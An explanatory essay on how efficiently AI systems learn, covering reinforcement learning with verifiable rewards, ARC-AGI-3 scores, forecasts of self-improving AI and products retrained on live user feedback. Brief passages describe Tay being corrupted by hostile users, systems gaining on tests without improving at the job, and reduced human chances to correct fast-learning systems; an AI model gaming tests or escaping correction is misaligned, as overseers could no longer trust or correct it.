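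The correction does not change the first row if there are 1,000 equally likely answers. *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes 60 small training runs on a task of this kind, in which the learner had to memorise a random number between 1 and N. The results agreed with the theory, which predicts that a learner shown the answer needs the same number of episodes whatever the size of N, while a learner told only whether its guess was right needs episodes in proportion to N. But nothing a model learned in pre-training could help it guess a random number.

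Reinforcement learning compares much worse with pre-training when episodes are long. Toby Ord of the University of Oxford estimated the effect in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Late in pre-training, each token supplies about 3 bits of information. In RLVR, the model may write 10,000 tokens before it receives one bit, which is 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less. Training on tasks that take a person an hour or two might need episodes of a million tokens, which would raise the ratio to about three million.

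Ord cautions that these figures are upper limits, and a model may absorb less from either kind of training. Ord also notes that a reward for partial success can carry more than one bit. The bits differ in value too, because knowing whether you succeeded at a task is nearly always relevant to it, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum is not. Ord guesses that the shortage leads models to improve greatly on the tasks they practise and much less on others.

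In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord looked for the inefficiency in OpenAI's published charts. On AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, giving a model 100 times as much computation to think with raised its score from about 20 to 80 percent. Achieving a similar rise through reinforcement learning took about 10,000 times as much training computation. Epoch AI objects in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) that there is little data on this and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls fast.

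Ord remarks that this slow improvement fits the shortage of information, but a constant shortage can't explain it. If each attempt were always 10,000 times less informative, the model would need 10,000 times as much computation to reach every score, but each tenfold increase in computation would still raise the score by as much as it would without the shortage. The curve would be flatter only if the information per unit of computation fell as training went on, which could happen if the model's answers kept getting longer.

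### Why a few bits can be enough

Reinforcement learning works surprisingly well given how little information it gets. One explanation is that nearly all the information in a reward is about the task. To predict a written solution token by token, a model has to learn the wording, the layout and the author's habits as well as the mathematics, whereas a reward for solving the problem does not depend on those details of style. Pre-training has already supplied the general knowledge, so the few bits that remain to be learned can make a large difference.

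*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument. In reinforcement learning, the features of an attempt that help it succeed are correlated with the reward, and its other features average out over many samples. A demonstration doesn't show which of its features mattered, so a model trained on demonstrations has to store them all.

If this explanation is right and only a few bits are missing, a very small change to the weights should be enough. Morris and colleagues froze a model with 7.6 billion weights and trained only 13 numbers (26 bytes), which shifted the weights along fixed directions. The model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 76 to 91 percent. When they trained the same 13 numbers to predict written solutions instead, the score reached only 83 percent. With 120 numbers, the scores were 95 and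 84 percent.

Training made three passes over 7,500 problems, with four attempts per problem in each pass. Those 90,000 attempts could provide at most 90,000 bits of reward. The 13 numbers can hold only 208 bits, which is less than 0.25% of that maximum.

This supports the explanation, but the experiments covered only mathematics. Qwen, the Chinese family of models used here, generally needed about a tenth as many trained parameters as Meta's Llama, possibly because it had seen similar problems in pre-training. A small change can also be hard to find. Bridgewater (2026) reports that reinforcement learning restricted to a few parameters often gives worse results because the reward is sparse. Its method is to train a model without the restriction first, then have a small student copy it token by token. The final change fits in a few kilobytes.

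*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses such compression to prove limits on how much worse a trained model can do on new problems than on its training problems. Informally, a change that fits in a few kilobytes can't store many memorised answers. Such guarantees assume that the new problems come from the same source as the training problems.

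The explanation also predicts that training a model to copy its own successful answers should work less well than reinforcement learning, since copying brings back all the irrelevant detail. The evidence for this prediction is less favourable. Hübotter and colleagues trained a model on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. GRPO raised its score from 27.9 to 41.2 percent, while copying successful answers raised it to 42.7 percent. The comparison is imperfect because the model had written those answers with the help of feedback on earlier failures, but copying clearly helped.

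### One problem and two million attempts

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reduced the training set to a single problem in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. The problem is to find the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail, and the last step is to take the cube root of 2,048. Training on this one problem raised a small Qwen model's score on MATH500, a test of 500 competition problems, from 36 to 74 percent. Training on 1,209 or 7,500 problems raised it to about 75 percent.

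The model attempted the sail problem 1,024 times at each step and reached its best score after 1,860 steps, or 1.9 million attempts, although the experiment is often described as learning from one example. The run with 7,500 problems reached its best score after about 1.2 million attempts. Wang and colleagues' method therefore needed far fewer problems, which people have to write and check, but it did not reduce the number of attempts.

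The base model could already do most of the sail problem. Before training, 58 percent of its answers were 12.7, the correct value to one decimal place. The answer key said 12.8, which the model gave 6 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues then changed the answer that earned the reward:

| Rewarded answer | Score on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| no training | 36.0% |
| 12.8, as in the answer key | 74.8% |
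| 12.7, more accurate | 73.4% |
| 4, a wrong answer that the model sometimes gives | 57.0% |
| 929,725, which it practically never gives | 64.4% |
| none, with only a bonus for varied output | 63.4% |

The model therefore gained 27 points without any reward. Much of the improvement came from correcting the form of its answers. In one case, the untrained model repeated the word "Highlight" and never reached an answer. Wang and colleagues found that such corrections also explain a large part of the gain from full training sets, though the sail problem produced some further gain.

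Automatic scoring can exaggerate such gains. *Same Answer, New Box* (2026) points out that a typical scoring program looks for the answer in one place, such as inside a particular box command. If training teaches a model to put its answers there, its score rises even when the answers haven't changed.

A Llama model gained much less, going from 40.8 to 45.8 percent after training on the sail problem. Training on the full set of 1,209 problems raised its score only to 43.2 percent, so the model seems to have had less existing ability for training to bring out.

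Later results differ on how widely training on one problem helps. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) repeated the experiment with logic puzzles. Training on one puzzle improved results on puzzles of the same type but not on other types. *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem improved results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that a problem written to combine several subjects improved them more. Both findings can be right, because the science questions may require skills that the model had learned in pre-training but used unreliably, while the other logic puzzles may have required methods that it lacked.

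Counting bits doesn't explain one of Wang and colleagues' findings. Within 100 steps, the model was solving the sail problem nearly every time, so the reward carried almost no information after that. Yet its average score on six mathematics tests rose another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps. Most of this later improvement disappeared when they removed the bonus for varied output, so the model may have benefited from practice at finding different ways to reach the same answer.

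### New abilities or old ones

RLVR may teach a model something new or only make it more consistent. To test this, researchers usually give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training, and count the problems it solves at least once. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran this test in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, using a Qwen model with four billion weights and 120 AIME problems.

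| Attempts per problem | Before RLVR | After RLVR | Combination of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% | 54.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

With one attempt, the trained model solves almost twice as many problems as the untrained one, but with 256 attempts its lead is gone. Earlier work had found the same pattern, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reproduced it on a larger Qwen model for about three dollars. Training raised that model's single-attempt score by 2.1 points, but with 64 attempts the untrained model solved more problems. *What Broke & Why* concludes that reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model and does not expand what it can do.

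The last column of the table complicates this conclusion. Zhang and colleagues let the untrained model write the text but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, which was at about 4 percent of positions. The combination recovered 90 percent of the gain on single attempts, and with 256 attempts it solved more problems than the trained model. Its lead over the untrained model is less certain because the margin of error includes zero.

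Some of the useful choices are trivial. Making the untrained model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always does, recovered 35 percent of the gain by itself. But simple rules couldn't reproduce the rest. The trained model often writes "Wait" before it checks a step. When Zhang and colleagues forced the untrained model to write "Wait" at points where the trained model tended to, the untrained model's score fell from 10 to 4.5 percent. The trained model had learned when a check was useful.

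The count of solved problems is an imperfect measure of ability. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23 percent of the time, and some of the untrained model's late successes may be lucky guesses. But no finite number of failed attempts can show that the model was unable to solve a problem before training.

Other papers that Zhang and colleagues cite report that longer training does extend the range of problems a model can solve, and that models can combine old skills into new ones. Other evidence suggests shallower learning. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) trained a model to find the longest increasing sequence within a list of numbers. When the model was rewarded for correct format as well as a correct answer, nearly all its responses contained Python code, up from 35 percent. But the model did not work through the code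 to get its answer, and seemed to rely on rules of thumb.

Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a new ability. If a model used to find a proof once in a million attempts and now finds it half the time, a theorist can say it always had the ability, even though it is new for users in practice. If training mainly makes rare successes common, a test that allows one attempt per task will understate what a short training run could bring out, as it would with MAML's starting weights.

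### More than one bit per attempt

A program that fails its tests usually produces an error message, such as "division by zero" with a line number. GRPO discards the message and uses only a reward of zero. Hübotter and colleagues' method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), makes use of the message through in-context learning.

In their example, a model has to write a function that returns all the numbers from 1 to n. It writes `list(range(1, n + 1))`, and the feedback tells it not to include n. SDPO then gives the same model the question together with the feedback, and measures how likely each token of the original answer now seems. The advantage of each token is

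A = log [ P(token, given question and feedback) / P(token, given question alone) ]

Most tokens seem about as likely as before, so their advantages are close to zero. If the probability of the "+" falls from 80 to 10 percent, its advantage is ln(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes the model less likely to write it. GRPO would have penalised every token in the answer equally.

On LiveCodeBench, SDPO reached 48.8 percent, compared with 41.2 percent for GRPO, and it matched GRPO's final score with a quarter of the attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tried a version that averaged the advantages over the whole answer, so that, like GRPO, it did not distinguish which tokens were at fault. This version still beat GRPO, which means the content of the feedback was useful in itself.

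The method also works when the checker reports only pass or fail. SDPO then shows the model one of its own correct answers from the same group and uses that answer to find the mistakes in the failed ones. On science questions and tool use, SDPO averaged 70.2 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for GRPO. In chemistry, one model trained with SDPO took 50 minutes to reach the score that GRPO reached in five hours. But in biology, GRPO scored higher than SDPO after five hours for both models tested.

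These savings depend on the head start from pre-training, because a model must be good at in-context learning to find its own mistakes. SDPO's advantage over GRPO was small with the smallest current model tested, and an older model with 1.5 billion weights did worse with SDPO than with GRPO. Training can also become unstable, because the model learns from its own judgement. When Hübotter and colleagues let that judgement change freely as the model changed, accuracy peaked at 36 percent and training eventually broke down. Tying the judgement to an earlier or averaged version of the model prevented the breakdown.

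SDPO can learn before its first success. Hübotter and colleagues tested it on individual programming problems that the base model had less than a 3 percent chance of solving in 64 attempts. SDPO used the error messages to update the weights after each failure, whereas a pass-or-fail reward gives the model nothing to learn from until it solves the problem. SDPO needed a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

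## 2025 and 2026: how far machine learners still trail people

SDPO and similar methods need few attempts because the model has already been pre-trained on trillions of tokens of text, more than a thousand times what anyone could read in a lifetime. People who compare human and machine learning disagree about whether to count this text, and their answer affects how soon they expect machines to learn as quickly as people do.

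### The case for an enormous gap

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) that leading models learn from close to a million times as much data as people do. A person who hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in some 200 million by adulthood, while developers train the leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The ratio is 100,000 at 20 trillion tokens and reaches a million only at 200 trillion.

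Patel's second example is driving. A teenager learns with about 20 hours of practice, or 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion with its driver-assistance system switched on. Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 even if the teenager's whole childhood counts as practice, but the factor depends on the fleet. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Waymo's miles take 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as many, and Tesla's take about 3,600 times as many. Miles driven are also only a rough guide to the miles a company trains on.

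Patel argues that the human genome is too small to hold the results of pre-training, in response to the common objection that evolution did this pre-training for us. The genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, while the largest models take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good settings and reward signals for a learner, but the brain still has to learn its equivalent of a model's weights within one lifetime.

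Another objection is that children also see, hear and touch things. Patel estimates that this sensory data adds tens or hundreds of billions of tokens, but points out that people born blind or deaf are just as intelligent without much of it.

Patel's case is strongest on what happens after pre-training. For each new skill, developers hire hundreds of experts to write examples and marking schemes. The model then makes hundreds or thousands of attempts at each task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. An educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, so missing background knowledge can't explain why a pre-trained model needs so much help.

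### What an infinitely large model would save

Larger models learn more from the same text, so developers might hope to close the gap by building bigger ones. Patel claims that even infinite size would cut the text needed only about tenfold. The claim rests on a formula that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, in what most researchers call the Chinchilla paper, after the model it introduced:

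loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

The loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token. N is the model's number of weights, D is the number of tokens it trains on, and E, A and B are constants. The size term, A/N^0.34, shrinks as the model grows, and the data term, B/D^0.28, shrinks as it trains on more text.

The computation that training takes is roughly proportional to N × D. For a fixed budget, the best split is the one at which 1 percent more weights and 1 percent more text would lower the loss by the same amount, which means

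0.34 × size term = 0.28 × data term

If we set the data term to 1, the rest follows:

- size term = 0.28/0.34 = 0.82
- size term + data term = 1.82
- an infinite model has a size term of zero, so its data term can rise to 1.82 without raising the loss
- the text needed falls by a factor of 1.82^(1/0.28), or about 8.5

Patel's figure is about right. In 2024 Besiroglu and colleagues re-analysed the data and corrected the exponents to roughly 0.35 and 0.37, which makes the factor about 7. Realistic increases in model size reduce the text needed by less. Patel compares the brain's 100 trillion connections with perhaps 5 trillion weights in a leading model. With the original exponents, a model 20 times larger, to match the brain, would need 4.5 times less text.

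The calculation assumes that the model starts from the best split between model size and training text. Developers often train a smaller model on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If a model was trained on ten times the optimal amount of text, making it infinitely large would cut the text it needs by a factor of 29. That would reduce 20 trillion tokens to about 700 billion, which is still 3,400 times what an 18-year-old has heard and read.

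Increasing model size alone therefore can't close the gap in word counts. But the formula describes only the loss of a model trained on a single pass through ordinary text. It doesn't cover repeated passes over the same text, practice in a simulator or learning from the context window. A small fall in loss might also bring a large gain in some skill, including learning from a few examples.

### The case that most of the gap is an unfair comparison

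The LessWrong essay that described Dreamer 4 argues that most of the gap between people and machines disappears once both start with the same prior knowledge. A program that learns a game from random weights has to learn what an object is, whereas a person already knows that ladders are for climbing and spikes are dangerous.

In 2018 Dubey and colleagues measured how much this knowledge helps by changing a simple platform game so that players could not rely on it. In one version they replaced recognisable objects with plain blocks, so players could not tell a key from a monster. In others they added distracting blocks, covered the background with textures that disguised the ladders, or turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled in an unfamiliar direction. People finished the original game in under two minutes, but took more than 20 minutes when the main visual cues about objects were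 removed together. Without those cues they explored almost at random, and many resorted to memorising sequences of moves.

Dubey and colleagues tested a reinforcement learning program on a smaller game. The program was largely unaffected when they hid what the objects were and what they were for, because it had never used that information. It did slow down when objects with the same function no longer looked alike.

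Prior knowledge therefore made at least a tenfold difference in this game, and probably more, because the players still knew that objects persist and that causes come before effects. The experiment doesn't show how people acquired this knowledge. Patel finds it remarkable that they learned most of it in childhood, from far less text than a language model reads.

According to the essay, children learn it mainly by looking. Each eye sends about a million nerve fibres to the brain, each carrying perhaps 10 bits a second. Allowing for the overlap between the two eyes, that comes to about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits by age 12. A training set of 40 trillion tokens, at 4 bits per token, holds about 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child has received 15 times as much information. But people born blind are not at a severe disadvantage in general intelligence, as we would expect them to be if all this visual data were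 essential.

A simpler problem with comparing word counts is that the child and the model end up with different abilities. A leading model knows more law, chemistry and foreign languages than any 18-year-old. Language models have also been better than people at predicting the next token since about 2022. Some of the model's trillions of training tokens went toward abilities that no person has, but nobody has worked out what share.

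Network size matters more in cars than in data centres, according to the essay. Tesla's current car computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion weights at 4 bits each. The human brain has some 150 trillion connections between its nerve cells. If one connection is equivalent to one weight, a crude assumption, a teenager's brain is almost 5,000 times larger than the network in the car. Tesla has to make up for its small network with a great deal of data.

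The essay also names some methods that developers of language models have hardly tried. RLVR trains a model only on attempts it has actually made, without a learned simulator to practise in. Developers have also had little reason to use less text. Training on the same text four times lowers the loss almost as much as training on four times as much fresh text, but fresh text has usually been cheaper. Most of the remedies would need more computation, so the essay predicts that machines will become both more sample-efficient and more expensive to train.

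Steven Byrnes objected in a reply that the remedies, even combined, don't yet let a machine learn as efficiently as a person. He argues that no known general learning algorithm could become a competent driver after the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading books, followed by 30 hours in a real car. If one could, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done.

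The essay's author conceded that a few ideas are missing, but gave a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. The enlarged program would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's computer. Two years of driving around the clock is almost 600 times as long as a human learner's 30 hours, though the program would start without the experience a person gains in childhood.

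Byrnes's objection shows that nobody has demonstrated such a learner, but it is weaker evidence about why. Even if a suitable algorithm were known, nobody would have demonstrated it if it needed a thousand times more memory than could fit in a car.

### ARC-AGI-3: learning a game without instructions

A direct comparison needs tasks that are new to both people and machines. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small video games built for this purpose. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs it, keeps some games hidden so that nobody can memorise them. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The player isn't told the rules or the goal, and earns no points for partial progress.

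The score measures sample efficiency, counting each action as one sample. For each level, it compares the number of actions the system took with the number people needed when they first played the game. A system scores 100 percent only if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as this human baseline. The score does not count how much the system calculates between actions or how much it read beforehand.

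The best of the leading models scored 0.51 percent when the test came out in March 2026. All scores below are on hidden games. The standard setup lets a model save notes and carry them forward, while the adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| Best model in March 2026 | 0.51% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July | 7.78% | |
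| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November | 81.2% | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The last three rows come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a report on the results of the foundation's yearly competition.

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the September model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. In the standard setup, raising its reasoning effort from medium to maximum increased its score from 38.6 to 62.7 percent. It also cut the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished the games in fewer moves and so had to be called less often.

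The two setups use the same weights, so most of the difference between them comes from memory. GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30 points when it can't keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had noticed the same problem in July, as *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled once it could keep its reasoning and condense its history.

Much of the progress came from models that built their own simulators of the games. In Zeng and colleagues' system, a model writes the game's rules as a program, checks the program against everything that has happened so far, and uses it to plan before acting. The system raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13 to 95 percent. This slightly overstates the gain, because Zeng and colleagues used a higher effort setting to rerun any game that scored below 80 and kept the better result. Another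 entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* accepts a proposed rule only if it reproduces the recorded history, and scored 99.9 percent on the public games for $654.

GPT-6 Astra worked in a similar way without being told to, writing compact rules in a shorthand it had made up. These rules are a world model in the same sense as those in the earlier Atari systems, but GPT-6 Astra wrote them within minutes, whereas SimPLe had to fit a neural network to 100,000 steps of play.

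Smaller models can do this too. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an openly available model run on a single graphics card without an internet connection. The model, whose weights were not trained on the test games, kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts, and scored 75.56 percent on the competition's public leaderboard.

### What the scores do to each case

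In January 2026 the foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), described leading models' reasoning as limited to what their knowledge covered, but by September a model could learn an unfamiliar game in fewer actions than most people. This is good evidence for the LessWrong essay's claim that a learner with rich enough knowledge needs very few examples of something new. It also counts against any version of Patel's case in which machines always learn slowly.

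The result does not change the word counts, however. GPT-6 Astra had been pre-trained on trillions of tokens before it played the games, just as the human testers had years of childhood experience. Its developers may also have trained it on many similar games, as DeepMind did with AdA. A hidden test set guards against memorised answers but not against that kind of practice. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a sceptic who has long argued for explicit world models, called the result impressive but complained that outsiders know little about how the system works. Marcus expects it to have trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world.

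The games also suit this way of learning. They are turn-based, so a model has unlimited time to think between moves, and a short program can capture their rules, which nobody can do for driving or running an office. The model keeps what it learns about a game only in its context and notes, whereas a person who has played ten such games is usually better at the eleventh and will still be better a month later.

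Robotics offers some evidence from outside games. Patel had argued that people learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not produced a robot that can do complex, open-ended work. Five months later, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5.2 could control robots on tasks it had never explicitly trained for (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). In a simulation with a two-armed robot, it did better than most systems built specifically to control robots. That suggests a good deal of transfer from other training, though a simulated benchmark is very different from a day's work in a kitchen.

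### Four ways the rest of the gap might close

The LessWrong essay predicts gradual progress, with developers adding world models, better reuse of text and larger networks one at a time. Each would improve sample efficiency somewhat but require more computation. Patel's June essay describes a version of this in which learning hardly improves. Companies collect examples of one common task after another until their models are familiar with most office work. A very inefficient learner can still be profitable this way, because a company trains it once and then uses it in billions of sessions.

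*Foom and Doom* (Byrnes, 2025) forecasts an abrupt jump in AI capability. Byrnes argues that the brain runs a learning algorithm nobody has yet discovered, and that language models are not a step towards it. He guesses that the right algorithm could learn to human level on a single gaming graphics card, and that perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of work would separate its first impressive results from a system that outperforms people in essentially every field. Developers would then have little warning, which would limit the time anyone has to correct such a system.

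The LessWrong essay disputes the hardware estimate. It estimates that training such a system would take at least a thousand times the computation that the best consumer card can provide, because the known ways to save samples all use more computation. That is a reasonable inference from existing methods, but Byrnes's forecast is about a method that doesn't exist yet, so there is little evidence to test either estimate against.

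A third route is for AI systems to do the research themselves. In June, Patel described this as the leading companies' plan but left open whether systems that learn slowly could discover how to learn quickly. By November, Patel had answered this question in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Earlier in the year, superintelligence had seemed most of a decade away to Patel, who now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

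Part of Patel's evidence is that AI already does some of this research. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. METR, an independent evaluation organisation, found that Anthropic's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's use of AI. These figures show faster research, but they don't measure how many samples a model needs to learn.

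Patel also gave great weight to progress in mathematics. In about three years, models went from adding four-digit numbers unreliably to solving one of the Millennium Prize problems. They solved it by persisting and connecting ideas from neighbouring fields, without proposing deep new theories. Patel argues that AI research rewards this kind of work, because a company only needs to know whether a new training recipe gives better results. It can use a recipe that nobody understands, whereas mathematicians want to understand why something is true.

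This was a change of mind about how soon the gap will close, but Patel still believes it exists. Eleven days later, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel repeated that models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities.

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that research inside a data centre can solve the problem. For most jobs, there are plenty of descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of someone doing the work. Without any data, even a learner that needs a thousand times less of it learns nothing. Automated researchers would also have trouble telling which of two learning algorithms was better, because they would have only their own tests to judge by, and a system can improve on a test without improving at the job. Reed concludes that AI systems will have to learn most skills by being used.

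ARC-AGI-3 weakens this argument only a little. It shows researchers can build a useful test of fast learning without access to anyone's workplace. A test of learning to negotiate a contract would be much harder to build, because nobody can program the other side's responses in advance.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and runs Safe Superintelligence, described a fourth route in an interview with Patel in November 2025. Sutskever said that models generalise far worse than people do, and that a system able to learn like a person might be 5 to 20 years away. Such a system might resemble a very bright, eager 15-year-old who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Its developer would release it before it could do any particular job, and it would learn by trial and error at work. Different copies could learn different jobs and pool what they learned.

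If Sutskever is right, a test before release could measure how well the system learns, but the system would not yet have the skills and habits that matter to its users. Testers would have more to examine on Patel's route, because the research that produces the fast learner happens inside the company. Once released, though, that learner would also develop skills and habits that did not exist when it was tested.

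Forecasters disagree less about the timing than these descriptions might suggest. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil has a median date of 2040 for full automation but also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and use robots for simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed.

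### The forecast of a model that never stops training

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a team Kokotajlo led, is a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the January 2027 entry, a fictional company trains a model called Agent-2 without ever stopping, updating its weights every day on data that the previous day's version generated. Reed notes that in the forecast, full automation of coding leads within a year to systems far better than the best people at every cognitive task.

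With a month to go, the leading developers still release separate, numbered versions. OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 in July to GPT-6 in September and GPT-6.2 in November. The intervals are short, but each version's weights stay fixed while people use it. The gains on ARC-AGI-3 came from models that learn within their context and from notes, which *AI 2027* gave a smaller role than daily training. The forecast may still prove right about companies' internal models, since Agent-2 was at first internal and outsiders can't see how often developers update such models. The closest public equivalents to daily training are a few narrower products, which learn from their users instead of from an earlier version's output.

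## 2025 and 2026: products retrained on their users within hours

Microsoft's chatbot Tay, an early attempt to let the public teach a product, lasted less than a day. Microsoft gave Tay a Twitter account on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained Tay on anonymised public data, that Tay would get smarter as more people talked to it, and that it would record its conversations to adapt to each person.

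Before releasing the chatbot Tay, Microsoft built filters, ran studies with varied groups of users and stress-tested it, according to the company's *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016). The company also had experience from China, where some 40 million people used a similar chatbot. On Twitter, a group of users set out to corrupt Tay. Within hours it was repeating offensive remarks and then producing its own (eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*). Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours of the launch (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*). By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets (Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*), or more than one a second.

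Microsoft blamed a vulnerability that it did not describe, so it is hard to tell how many of the tweets came from learning and how many Tay was repeating on request. Tay is therefore weak evidence about learning, but it shows that testing with friendly users can miss what hostile users will do. Microsoft could act quickly because the tweets were public and clearly a failure.

### The argument for learning from live use

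Nine years later, Silver and Sutton (2025) argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that AI systems should get most of their training from their own experience. David Silver led DeepMind's work on Go, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. They think developers are running out of human-written data good enough to improve a strong model, and that a system trained to imitate people can't discover what people don't yet know. Their example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind mathematics program that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker.

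Silver and Sutton want a system to learn over months or years in one continuous stream, with rewards that come from the consequences of its actions. Someone who has eaten a cake knows whether it is good, which an expert could only guess from the recipe. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. Since no single measurement captures what a user wants, a second network would combine several into a reward, and the combination would change over time based on the user's satisfaction.

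They accept that such systems would give people fewer opportunities to step in and might be harder to interpret. But they also expect some safety benefits. A system that keeps learning can adapt when its surroundings change, and can detect that it is upsetting people. Its developers can correct a badly chosen reward step by step, before it does much damage. Physical trials also take time, which may limit how fast a system can improve itself.

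That last point holds for a new drug, which still needs trials on patients, but is much weaker for software, where a user may accept or reject a suggestion within seconds. The argument about correcting the reward depends on users showing concern, which they may not do if they like the bad behaviour.

### Cursor Tab: two hours per step

The code editor Cursor is the clearest public example of rapid retraining. Its Tab model suggests a programmer's next edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing Tab. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how the company trains the model on programmers' responses to these suggestions.

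Suppose the model should show a suggestion only if the chance p that the user will accept it is at least 25 percent. The reward could then be 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. The average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 percent, so a model that maximises its reward learns to make suggestions only above that threshold. The real reward also accounts for the length of a suggestion and possible jumps to other places in the code.

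Cursor trains Tab with a policy-gradient method, which needs examples of what the current model does. Each update changes the weights, so the responses already collected come from an older model, and Cursor has to release the new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next update. Most companies release a model after training it, but Cursor's releases are part of the training. Releasing a checkpoint and collecting the data for the next step takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

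The resulting model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30. The number of unwanted suggestions would fall from 70 to 49.

Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day, or 25 to 33 million in the time one step takes, so this speed isn't evidence that it learns from few samples. A competitor with a thousandth of the traffic would need two to three months to collect as much data.

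### Composer: a new checkpoint every five hours

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle of about five hours:

1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint. One cycle collects billions of tokens.
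2. Cursor's software converts these responses into rewards, which depend partly on the edits the model makes.
3. The training system uses the rewards to adjust all the model's weights.
4. Cursor runs the new checkpoint through its test suites, including CursorBench, its own set of realistic programming tasks, to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the checkpoint and the cycle starts again.

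Cursor measured the gains for Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users at the same time. Users kept 2.28 percent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied replies, and the model responded 10.3 percent faster. If these are relative changes and users had previously kept 800 of every 1,000 edits, they would now keep 818. The gains are modest, but a company that can release several checkpoints a day may be able to accumulate them.

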